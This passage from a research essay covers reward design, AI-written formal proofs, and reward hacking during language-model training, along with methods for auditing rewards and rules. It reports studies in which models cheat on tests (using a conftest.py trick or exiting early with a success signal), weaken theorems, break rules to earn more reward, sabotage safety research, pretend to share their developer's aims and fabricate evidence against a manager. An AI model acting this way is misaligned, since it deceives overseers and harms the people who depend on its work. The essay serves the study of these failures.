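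These were three research prototypes, so the numbers do not show how common such bugs are in verified software generally. They do suggest checking the connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools, which typically came to only a few hundred lines. The researchers' tests of those parts detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

### What the proofs for 123 libraries cover

Until recently, proofs like these took too much work for most projects. Proving the correctness of the seL4 operating-system kernel, which has about 8,700 lines of C, took years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's language model, Claude, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

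The specifications came from existing *fuzz tests*, small programs that run a library on large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes how the project automatically converted these tests into formal statements for Claude to prove. The proofs total about 180 million lines. The work also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

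EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the scope. For 239 test programs, the proofs show that the program exits normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers wrote into the code). No amount of ordinary testing could cover so many inputs. But the guarantee has limits:

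- **The code.** It applies to what the test programs run. A function that no test calls could still crash.
- **The machine.** It applies to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Most desktop computers and servers use other processors, for which a compiler produces different machine code.
- **The result.** It rules out crashes, but not wrong answers, unless the test contains an assertion that would catch them. A decompression library that returned an empty file for every input could pass.

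The empty file resembles the program repairs that passed their tests by deleting functionality. In one case, the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib compression, Claude proved the stronger claim that the code follows the published standard.

Proofs about compiled code remove one possible source of error, because nobody has to trust the compiler. They are also spreading beyond RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a Linux program from start to finish on x86, which is much more widely used than RISC-V but harder to model.

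The processor model can also contain mistakes. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents verified xv6, a small operating-system kernel. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof has about 1.6 million, or roughly 240 for each line of the kernel. The project found 11 bugs in the kernel and one in the RISC-V model on which the proof relied. The finished proof shows, among other things, that the kernel does not crash, but not that every program keeps making progress or that one program cannot read another's data.

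Testing can help check a proof's assumptions. *Keel* (2026) presents a verified program that checks proofs inside the Linux kernel. Its developers ran it on about 64 million deliberately altered inputs to see whether the compiled program behaved on a real machine as the proof assumed. It never crashed or hung. The same tests found five bugs in another checker that the developers ran alongside it.

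### What becomes scarce when proofs are cheap

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make formal verification much cheaper, partly because a small, reliable checker rejects any invalid step a language model writes, and the model can try again. The library and kernel proofs support this prediction. But the checker establishes only that the theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions. Someone still has to make sure that the definitions match the real system and that the theorem is worth proving. Proposals to base AI safety in general on proofs require the same work.

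Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that this work is now the bottleneck. They write for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but they cite several studies that support it. In one, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database. Claude produced essentially a textbook version of Etcd's protocol, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's actual code. Formal models written by leading language models scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for matching the real program.

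Another study gave language models false statements to translate into formal mathematics. One statement was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51, when the correct value is 5 × 9 = 45. A model added the assumption that x is a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) in its translation. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything can be proved from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. A checker would correctly accept the proof because every step is valid.

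In a third study, an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics into formal statements. The software accepted 89.5% of them, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. Having a second language model review the output only partly solves this problem. In another study, language models wrote specifications for programs, and language-model judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications.

Tolmach and Klaus also warn that an AI agent rewarded during training for completing proofs can get more reward by weakening a theorem until it is easy to prove than by finding the bug that makes the original false.

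## What changes when language models are trained on designed rewards, or write them?

Developers now train language models partly by reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program, such as a proof checker, can grade. For a coding task, the model writes several solutions and hand-written tests score each one. For a mathematics problem, a checker compares the final answer with the known one. These tests and checkers are hand-built structure, like a driving reward.

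Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that such checks are objective but narrow. A checker that reads only the final answer gives the same score to a valid proof and to a made-up argument that ends in the right number. When the grader is a second language model, the model in training can learn to produce whatever the grader scores highly, including answers with errors the grader misses.

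### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

A grader that rewards cheating is a designer's error. The agents described so far mostly learned only the behaviour that the error rewarded. The bicycle agent rode in circles, but it did not pick up other bad habits as a result. But training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes produces many other kinds, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*.

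In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training became misaligned in other ways too. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute. They describe how the original team made sure the models knew how to cheat, either by explaining the tricks in the instructions or by first training the models on invented articles and blog posts about them. One trick used conftest.py, a settings file that the testing software loads automatically, to make failed tests count as passed.

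Once the models learned to cheat, they misbehaved in situations that the reward had never covered. They reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developer's aims. More varied safety training reduced this misbehaviour, as did *inoculation prompting*, in which the training instructions tell the model that cheating is acceptable. The models still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour did not follow. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes inoculation prompting as the most reliable of the measures the team tried.

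Jose and Stastny reproduced the main result with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They deliberately made the tests wrong for 103 coding problems, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program with a success signal before any test ran, or by recognising the test inputs and printing the expected outputs. Afterwards they measured misbehaviour in other settings. In one scenario, the model works as a trading assistant and learns that the firm will expand its role if one more human manager turns out to have broken securities rules. It can then invent the evidence.

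Models that had learned to cheat scored clearly worse on these measures. Models that trained on a version without the loopholes did not, and neither did models that cheated under an inoculation prompt, which included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case".

This comparison separates the designers' error from the learner's unusually well. Honest work fails those tests, so even a perfect learner would cheat on them, which makes the cheating the designers' error. But the reward didn't favour framing a colleague, and a perfect learner could have cheated without doing so, so the framing is learned misalignment. The inoculation prompt removes most of the learned misalignment but leaves the faulty tests and the cheating in place, while closing the loopholes removes both the cheating and the learned misalignment.

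Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that present reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in training environments. The model's answers then favoured reward hacking, even when questioners challenged them. After training on the faulty tests, though, its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without training on the documents. The model's stated view of reward hacking was therefore a poor guide to how learning to do it would affect the model.

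Misalignment also spreads more in some models than in others. Golechha and colleagues trained four open models, which cheated consistently but varied in whether they became more widely misaligned. One of their worst models misbehaved in an average of 12.8% of trials across six tests, but the rate was 65% in the trading scenario and averaged only 2.4% in the other five. The largest model, with about 120 billion parameters, changed little when its instructions described the tricks. Jose and Stastny note that the British team found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting, perhaps because there was less misalignment to prevent.

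### Graders that reward wrong answers

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested a much cruder error by the designer. At OpenAI, they trained versions of the reasoning model o3-mini, each with a grader that rewarded bad answers in one of four areas (health, law, car maintenance or computer security), as if someone had flipped the sign of the reward, as in Carey's example of a faulty agent. The models learned to give bad answers in those areas, and they also became more likely to promote illegal or harmful acts in reply to unrelated questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world.

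A grader returns only a number, so it cannot have taught the models these other answers one by one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training draws on something already in the model. This fits some of the models' written reasoning, which mentioned taking on characters such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy persona". In GPT-4o, an earlier model, the team also found a pattern of internal activity that they linked to toxic characters in text. Strengthening the pattern made the model misaligned, and weakening it in misaligned models reduced the misalignment.

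A developer would presumably notice a grader that rewards bad medical advice. When the same team studied models that had hacked the rewards of real coding tasks, it found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. It also found that after a model had learned to write insecure code, further training on just 200 harmless examples fully suppressed its misalignment on the team's questions.

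*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) makes that last result look weaker. The researchers also trained models on insecure code and then on harmless examples, up to 10,000 of them, after which the models passed the standard questions. But the misbehaviour returned when the instructions asked for answers formatted as Python code, as in the harmful training. Mixing the two kinds of data had a similar effect. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions and 22.3% of the time with the Python format.

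Inoculation prompting had the same weakness. Instructions that resembled the inoculation prompt could trigger the misbehaviour, even if they meant the opposite. Dubiński and colleagues mostly trained models to imitate examples written by other systems. The effect shrank but did not disappear when a model learned from its own outputs, which is closer to reinforcement learning.

### One reward, opposite effects

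The harm caused by a flawed reward can depend on seemingly minor details of the setting, even when the flaw stays the same. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to satisfy simulated users. Half of the users wanted what was good for them, while the rest wanted something short-sighted, such as encouragement to start smoking to stay thin. They measured how much more a model encouraged harm with the second group than with the first.

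In a scenario where the model was a therapist, larger models tended to do less harm. The rank correlation between size and harm was −0.84, where −1 would mean that a larger model always did less harm than a smaller one. In a similar scenario with a general-purpose chatbot, the correlation was +0.81, meaning that larger models tended to do more harm.

Eshuijs and colleagues then changed the chatbot scenario step by step until it resembled the therapy one. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and greater harm. The correlations came close to those in the therapy scenario only when the researchers also stated outright that the users were vulnerable and removed a subtler cue, an approval-seeking writing style. Larger models seem better at both heeding explicit warnings and picking up and exploiting hints.

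The perfect-learner test is inconclusive here because a model could also earn high reward safely, for instance by asking the user questions. The designers left both routes open, and the model's earlier training helped determine which one it took. In the therapy scenario, two 7-billion-parameter models without the usual instruction and safety training did about as much harm as the smallest chat models. These results come from simulated users and fairly small models, so they are weak evidence of how often real users would be harmed.

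### Useful work without permission

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) studies a reward that accurately measures useful work but not whether the agent had permission to do it that way. In one task, an agent completes computing jobs, and its instructions limit how many requests it may send to an outside service. The software does not enforce this limit. The agent can finish the basic task within the limit, but extra requests let it do more work and earn more reward.

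Shen trained a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks of this kind, once rewarding only the work and once with a penalty for any violation. The table shows the results when permission was limited. A "profitable violation" is one that earns more than any permitted way of doing the task.

| Measure | Before training | Reward for work only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable violations | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
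| Task completed with no violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Useful work done (share of the maximum) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |

The agent rewarded for work alone got most of its extra work done by breaking a rule it had been told about. It also began to commit violations in cases where Shen had seen none before training. A developer who looked only at the last row would still conclude that this reward had produced the best agent.

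The size of the penalty matters. If λ is the penalty, obeying the rule becomes the best policy only when

λ > (best reward with a violation) − (best reward without one).

If breaking the rule can earn 1.0 and the best permitted result earns 0.7, a penalty of 0.2 is smaller than the 0.3 gap, so cheating still earns 0.1 more. Shen could calculate the gap because the tasks were artificial, and used a penalty of 1. In real work, a designer would rarely know the gap or have a complete list of violations to penalise.

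The agent learned to break the rules even when only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded violations. It learned more slowly, but after 128 updates its rate of profitable violations on the computing task was 97.9%. Adding the penalty after an agent had learned to break the rules only partly reversed the behavior.

Training with the penalty also helped the agent follow other kinds of rules. In a set of new tasks, the evidence and approvals an agent needed before publishing its work could change partway through. The agent trained with the penalty finished 89.1% of these tasks without a violation, compared with 53.1% for the agent trained without it. Both did all the useful work. Shen used one small model, and whether larger models would change as much is untested.

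### Why the two errors cannot be traded as separate amounts

A designer can often trade asymptotic bias against overfitting, but the experiments with language models are evidence against a similar fixed trade-off in alignment risk between the designer's errors and the learner's. Faulty tests are a designer's error, and in some models they also produced a learned error in behaviour that no test had scored. Closing the loopholes reduced both errors.

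The amount of learned error also depends on things that a list of flaws in the reward would leave out. It changed with one sentence in the instructions in Jose and Stastny's experiment, and with the description of the chatbot's role in the work of Eshuijs and colleagues. Some models learned to cheat and otherwise changed little. But a designer who tolerates a small flaw in a grader because it affects only a few coding tasks is assuming that its effects will stay in those tasks.

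### How a model designs a reward

Experts find rewards hard to write, as the experiments by Booth and colleagues showed, so researchers have tried giving the job to language models. The best-known system is Eureka, which Ma and colleagues published in 2024. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the University of Edinburgh, describes how it works:

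1. A language model reads a description of the task and the source code of the simulator, then writes several reward functions in Python.
2. The system trains a separate policy on each one.
3. It scores the policies on the task and keeps the reward function that produced the best policy.
4. It reports to the language model how each part of that reward changed during training, and the model writes revised versions.

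In one run, the model wrote eight reward functions for training a robot arm to press a button, and all of them passed the checks for coding errors. The best produced a policy that pressed the button in 89% of attempts, and the worst produced one that never did.

Written as a formula, the system looks for

R* = the reward R that maximises the expected value of F(policy trained on R),

where F is the score in step 3. In Eureka a person supplies F. The model takes over the shaping, and the human designer still has to define success. If F is wrong, even a perfect search over reward functions will return one that produces the wrong behaviour.

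The BIRD benchmark runs different versions of this loop under the same conditions. It compared six published methods on simulated robots, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. REvolve, which keeps a varied population of rewards instead of a single winner, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. The other methods were hard to tell apart.

They also tested 30 design choices, including several of their own, and only four clearly helped: giving the model a longer history of its attempts, summarising the feedback, scoring by task success, and judging each policy at the point in training where it earned the most from its own reward. Elaborate search strategies and tips on reward engineering showed no clear benefit. Starting from an existing method, the researchers then tried 24 configurations and found two simple recipes that outranked all six published methods. So people's intuitions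 seem to be unreliable both when they design rewards and when they design the procedure that designs them.

Extra rounds of revision did not make the model's rewards more like those human experts had written for the same tasks. Across 40 combinations of method and manipulation task, the distance between the two shrank significantly in one case and grew in ten, but the policies still improved. A model-written reward function can therefore work well in training even if it rewards different things from the human version.

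### High scores for hopping and rocking

The researchers measured success on BIRD's two humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, with the simulator's built-in reward. Of 67 trained policies, 9 earned more than 75% of this reference reward. Human raters judged all 9 unnatural. The simulated bodies flailed forward instead of walking or crawling as a person would.

To check whether the training was to blame, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and both scored about as well. The fault therefore lies at least partly in the human-written reference reward. A language model that designs rewards to raise that score can reproduce the fault without making a mistake of its own.

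The most worrying example comes from simulated care. A policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward, but at one point it pressed the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

The study had only two raters, both co-authors. They agreed fairly well on whether a policy had done its task (a correlation of 0.83) and less well on whether it looked natural (0.54). But on the humanoid tasks, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, so other raters would probably have judged those policies much the same way. The evidence from the scripted policies and the force on the arm does not depend on subjective judgment.

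Some methods avoid a hand-written score by asking a vision-language model to judge frames from a recording. This moves the definition of success into another learned system. A still image does not show how hard a robot is pressing, and in some of BIRD's clips the camera angle hid the outcome. The model scored those clips anyway, and people found the problem when they looked at them. The model's judgements also differed most from the benchmark score on the best policies, where an improving system would most need them to be accurate.

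### Diagnosing failed rewards

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, treat a bad model-written reward as a program to debug. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 write rewards for small grid worlds, where an agent might have to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. Two faults recurred. One was *reward flooding*, in which small rewards for routine steps together outweigh the reward for finishing. For example, one reward gave 0.02 for every step forward, so the agent walked in circles, much like the bicycle agent 28 years earlier, and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. The other was misreading the simulator, for example by confusing the codes for different actions. Rewards too small to have any effect were a rarer fault.

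In one of the door tasks, an estimated 96% of the variation in success came from which reward the model wrote, and almost none from the training that followed. The estimate is rough, with an interval from 66% to 100%. Most of the failures in that task were therefore design errors that better training would have done little to fix.

Wang and colleagues ran a short training trial with each reward and looked for warning signs, such as high reward with few successes. They sent these signs to the model and asked it to revise the reward. Compared with a single attempt at writing the reward, success rose from 58.3% to 97.6% on the door task and from 31.2% to 86.7% on a harder task.

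Their controls weaken the obvious explanation. Giving the model a fixed list of common faults, without diagnosing its particular reward, achieved 87.6% and 70.7%. When the prompt for the single attempt also included this list and a full description of the simulator, revision produced no reliable gain in any of six comparisons across three language models. The full description also eliminated the detectable misreadings of the simulator, so some of the model's errors had arisen because people told it too little.

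A short trial can also give a misleading ranking of rewards. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared candidate rewards by copying a partly trained agent and training each copy briefly on a different reward. While the agent was still weak, the ranking was unstable or favoured a reward for rough progress. Later, a reward closer to the real task won. On a task where a robot arm opens a cabinet, training briefly on the rough-progress reward and then switching to the closer one gave a final success score of 0.163, compared with 0.022 for using the closer one throughout. No single schedule worked best for every set of model-written rewards. A system like Eureka, which keeps the winner of each round, could therefore discard the better reward because the agent can't yet benefit from it. Many of the people in the study by Booth and colleagues did something similar.

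### A readable design from a learned designer

A model-written reward is a short program, so a person can read, test and change it. Anyone who knows about reward flooding can spot a line that adds 0.02 to the reward for each step forward. In this respect, the reward is like any other hand-built structure. If the agent in the grid world got more reward for walking in circles than for finishing, the designer made the error.

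But the designer was also a trained model, so the perfect-learner test applies to it too. If people gave it a wrong description of the task or a wrong score to aim for, the fault began with them. If both were adequate, the fault lies in what the model had learned. The same line of code can be a designer's error for one system and a learned error for another. Deleting the line repairs the reward, but the model may write a similar line for the next task. If many teams use the same model, their rewards may all contain the same mistake.

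A reader also can't tell from the code why the model wrote it. A bonus that teaches an agent the wrong behavior looks the same whether the model made a mistake, was trying to get a high benchmark score, or was trying to make the agent fail. The last possibility is speculative, and the reward-writing experiments above concern mistakes, not sabotage. But some of the models that learned to cheat on faulty tests later sabotaged safety research, and developers may ask such models to write future tests.

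## How are designer errors found?

A designer's error is in something a person wrote or chose, so an auditor can often look for it directly instead of waiting for a trained system to misbehave. Some methods need only the text of the rules, while others need people's judgements, a second reward function, a simulator, or enough money to rebuild the system. These methods also include the eight checks for driving rewards, the screening of hospital alerts, and proofs that a language contains no solution.

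### Checking rules without running them

Paschke, in *Verification, Validation and Integrity of Distributed and Interchanged Rule Based Policies*, lists faults that a program can look for in a set of rules:

- **Conflict.** Two rules reach opposite conclusions from the same facts.
- **Gap.** No rule reaches a conclusion from some valid set of facts.
- **Redundancy.** A rule repeats another, or adds conditions to a rule that already applies without them.
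- **Unreachability.** A rule has conditions that can never be true.

Seneviratne, Capuzzo and Van Woensel (2025), in *Explainability-Driven Quality Assessment for Rule-Based Systems*, use a lender's rules as an example. Here is a version with some faults added:

1. The debt ratio is monthly debt divided by monthly income.
2. If the debt ratio is below 0.35, approve the loan.
3. If the debt ratio is above 0.40, refuse the loan.
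4. If the credit score is below 620, refuse the loan.

| Applicant | Debt | Income | Debt ratio | Credit score | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | $2,000 | $5,000 | 0.40 | 680 | None |
| Beth | $1,500 | $5,000 | 0.30 | 605 | Approve and refuse |
| Charlie | $1,000 | $5,000 | 0.20 | 700 | Approve |

Rules 2 and 4 conflict for anyone with a low debt ratio and a low credit score, such as Beth. No rule covers people like Alex, who have an acceptable score and a ratio from 0.35 to 0.40. A program can find both faults by comparing the rules' conditions, without applicant data.

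Suppose the lender now approves everyone with a ratio below 0.35 and a score of at least 620, and refuses everyone else. These rules have no conflicts or gaps. But if the lender's policy set the limit at 0.45 and somebody typed 0.35, the rules will wrongly refuse Alex and other qualified applicants whose ratios fall between the two limits. The automatic checks will miss this mistake because they find inconsistencies, and the mistyped limit doesn't create one.

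In *Verification of Confliction and Unreachability in Rule-Based Expert Systems with Model Checking*, Pira, Miralvand and Soltani (2014) demonstrated such a check on five abstract rules. Their tool found a conflict and an unreachable rule, which they said the designer must remove. That advice depends on which facts they allowed at the start, because the rule needed a fact that no other rule could supply but that a user might enter in a real system.

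These checks can take a lot of computation for large rule bases, because the number of situations to explore can grow exponentially. Pira and colleagues calculate that their method needs only (m + 3)² states for m rules, or about 253,000 for a system with 500 rules, roughly the size of MYCIN. But this figure leaves out the facts, each of which can be true, false or unknown, so the real number could be far larger.

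Paschke recommends test cases instead, which pair some facts with the conclusion an expert expects. Rule authors write them in the same language as the rules, so they can store the tests with the rules and rerun them after every change. A test checks only the conclusion, so nobody has to trace how the rules reached it. Seneviratne and colleagues generate explanations for people to judge. Their tool can show which rule led to Alex's refusal, compare Alex with Charlie, or find a small change that would have led to approval. A loan officer who knew the policy might then notice the wrong limit.

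### Comparing a reward with people's rankings

For a reward function, an auditor can ask people to rank some outcomes and check whether the reward ranks them the same way. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure the agreement with the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*:

σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)].

P is the number of pairs that are in the same order in the person's ranking and the reward's ranking, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X₀ counts pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y₀ counts pairs tied only in the person's. The result ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

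Their example has four outcomes for a car, one of which is a gamble:

| Outcome | Expected total reward | Rank by reward | Likely rank by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% chance of a safe trip, 10% chance of a crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

The four outcomes make six pairs. The reward's ranking matches the person's on every pair except the gamble and staying parked, so σ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Without the gamble, σ would be a perfect 1. Unlike most of the driving rewards in the survey by Knox and colleagues, this reward ranks a crash below staying parked, but it still allows far too much risk.

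The coefficient weights every disagreement equally. A reward that ranked staying parked above a safe trip but ranked everything else correctly would also score 0.67, even though an agent trained on it would never leave its parking space.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, using the food-and-water task that many experts had failed at in the study by Booth and colleagues. The participants repeatedly chose between two reward functions after seeing a ranking of 12 episodes. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. They also rated the workload lower with the coefficient, at 1.96 instead of 3.19 on a seven-point scale. The ranking came from the task's exact score, though, so the experiment did not show how well the method works when people's rankings contain mistakes.

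In a follow-up with a harder task, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) asked another 11 practitioners to set the eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. This time, one of the researchers had judged 148 pairs of landings, and the participants saw 15 of these pairs. Everyone could check which landing in each pair their reward favoured, but only six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups were very small and the results varied a lot within them, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

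The method takes human time. Participants who saw the coefficient still adjusted their weights an average of 44 times, and someone had to judge the landings first. The method can also miss a fault if the ranked outcomes are too similar. For example, if every trip in the sample is equally smooth, the rankings cannot show that the reward ignores passengers' comfort. The spacecraft study assumed that its eight terms were enough to express what the expert wanted, so it did not test whether participants would notice a missing term.

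### Measuring the distance between two rewards

An auditor who already has a trusted reward function can compare a new one with it. Comparing the numbers directly would be misleading, because potential-based shaping and multiplication by a positive constant change the numbers without changing the best policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed a measure called *EPIC* that ignores both. It removes the shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′), for taking action a in state s and reaching s′, with

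C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The capital letters S, A and S′ inside the brackets stand for randomly chosen states and actions, and E is the average over them. If shaping raises the potential of s by 1, then R(s, a, s′) falls by 1 and −R(s, A, S′) rises by 1, so the change cancels out. EPIC then takes a sample of steps, calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards, and turns it into a distance:

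D = √[(1 − ρ)/2].

The distance between two reward functions is 0 if they are equivalent, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites. Calculating it does not require training an agent. In one simple task, approximating a full set of comparisons took 17 seconds.

The result depends on which steps the auditor samples. To show this, Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a maze. It matches the true reward almost everywhere, but is higher near one out-of-the-way spot than at the real goal. The table compares Mirage with a reward learned from labelled examples. The last column gives the average true reward per episode after training, and numbers closer to zero are better.

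| Reward used in training | Distance from true reward, random steps | Distance, expert's steps | Distance, mixture of both | True reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5.2 |
| Learned from labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage looks closer to the true reward than the learned reward does when both are compared on the random sample. Random movement rarely reaches the spot where Mirage is wrong, and an expert has no reason to go there, but an agent trained on Mirage does go there. Only the mixture of random and expert steps covered the spot well enough to reveal the problem.

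Gleave and colleagues proved a limit on the harm, which also shows why a small distance may not be reassuring:

loss of true reward ≤ 16K‖R‖₂ D / (1 − γ).

‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. Under either reward's best policy, no step is more than K times as common as it is in the sample. If an agent is certain to take a step that makes up one in 100,000 steps in the sample, K is at least 100,000 and the limit is almost useless.

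In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) found another weakness in EPIC by proving that a small EPIC distance does not limit the share of the attainable reward that an agent could lose. That share matters because a loss of 1 may be trivial where an agent can earn 1,000, but disastrous where it can earn only 1. Their own family of measures does limit the share, and takes account of how the environment works. In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, one of these measures had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Estimates in larger environments can be rough, however. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was about 0.9, although the rewards were ranked by distance as expected.

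All these measures need a second reward for comparison. If the trusted reward and the new one both ignore pedestrians, the distance between them can be zero.

### Searching for situations that go wrong

A designer usually tests a reward in a few situations, corrects it, and discovers the remaining faults later. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, try to bring the discovery forward. Their method treats the designer's reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and as reliable only in the situations the designer has considered:

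1. The designer chooses weights for the terms of a reward so that a simulated car behaves well in some situations.
2. The method finds many other sets of weights that would explain this choice.
3. It searches for a new situation in which the designer's answer would best narrow down those possibilities.
4. The designer watches the car in that situation and revises the reward, and the process repeats.

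He and Dragan tested this with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who designed rewards for a car merging across a simplified motorway. The resulting rewards led to fewer violations, such as collisions and leaving the road, than rewards designed using random situations or those with the most nearby obstacles. Some of the most useful situations looked easy. In one, the car crashed on an almost empty road with two other cars. In others, it narrowly missed another vehicle without breaking any of the seven rules used to count violations, so a search for broken rules alone would have overlooked these situations.

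The search takes a lot of computation because it has to plan a route for every combination of weights and situation. With 100 of each, it makes 10,000 plans per round. It also needs a simulator and a realistic range of situations to search. If nobody includes pedestrians in that range, the search cannot produce a situation with one. The method also assumes that some choice of weights would produce good behaviour everywhere. The designer can add a missing term, but only after recognising that one is missing.

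### Tests that do not need the right answer

Sometimes an auditor can run a system on as many cases as necessary, but finding the correct answer for even one is expensive. With tax software, for example, it may require an accountant or a lawyer. *Metamorphic testing* avoids the need for those answers by checking whether the system's outputs for related cases compare as they should. For instance, a blind American taxpayer should never receive a smaller refund than an otherwise identical taxpayer who can see.

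For *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (2022), Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues worked with legal and tax experts to write 16 such relations. They used them to test four yearly versions of OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program. A random search could try tens of thousands of cases for one relation in 15 minutes. The tests found missing eligibility conditions, wrong results when the refund was close to zero, and faults in a newly added option.

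One relation concerned a tax credit for people on low and moderate incomes. In 2020, a married couple filing jointly with an income above $56,844 could not receive it, so claiming it should not have changed their refund. The 2020 program failed every test of this relation. A user could easily miss such a fault and still be liable for it, because the US Tax Court has ruled that misusing tax software, even by accident, is no defence against penalties for an inaccurate return.

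The tests also had to change with the law. *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the tests showed the developers had not correctly updated the program for new legislation. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues also describe a case in which faulty code was never corrected, but a later change in the law made the expected result match the code's output.

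Passing the tests does not prove that a program is correct. When 90 related cases in a row pass, the researchers accept with high confidence that at least 95% of such cases would pass, but up to 5% could still fail. The tests also vary only the information that the program requests, so they cannot reveal a missing question. An earlier government study found this kind of omission in several tax programs, which never asked about special relief for victims of Hurricane Katrina.

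A relation can also be too weak to catch an error. Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*, consider a program that wrongly taxes all income at 12%. The correct rates for a single person are 10% on the first $11,600 and 12% on income above that, up to $47,150. Someone who earns $20,000 should pay $2,168, but the program charges $2,400. It still passes a test that checks whether people with higher incomes pay more tax.

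A stronger test compares how fast the tax rises at different incomes. The tax should rise by $500 between $5,000 and $10,000, and by $600 between $20,000 and $25,000. The faulty program adds $600 both times, so a test that requires the second increase to be larger would catch it. But one formula that Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues print for this purpose would accept the flat tax. It requires two rates of increase to differ by less than 0.12, and under a flat tax the difference is zero. Tests are also built by hand, so they can contain designer errors too.

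Writing relations takes expert time, so the same team had language models extract them from tax documents while other instances wrote the program. In the worst case, this system's code for complex tax rules passed 45% of the time, compared with 9% to 15% for larger models working alone. All the models were from 2024, and current ones may do much better. But if the models that write the code and the tests misread a tax rule the same way, the wrong program will pass.

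### Changing one assumption at a time

An auditor who can rebuild the system can remove or loosen one part of the structure, rerun the system, and see what changes. Gleave and colleagues describe two reward functions for a small grid that lead to the same best route when every move succeeds. If the agent slips often enough, one of them favours a detour that loses 1 point but avoids a "cliff" with a penalty of 4 points. If the direct route has two steps beside the cliff and the agent slips over the edge with probability p on each, its expected loss is roughly 8p, so the detour is better once p exceeds about one in eight. A designer who had assumed perfect movement would see the difference between the reward functions only after dropping that assumption.

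Gottesman and colleagues ran this kind of test when they re-clustered their sepsis patients and found that the sepsis policy depended heavily on an arbitrary choice. MYCIN's researchers ran another by rounding its certainty factors, and found that its treatment advice did not depend on precise numbers.

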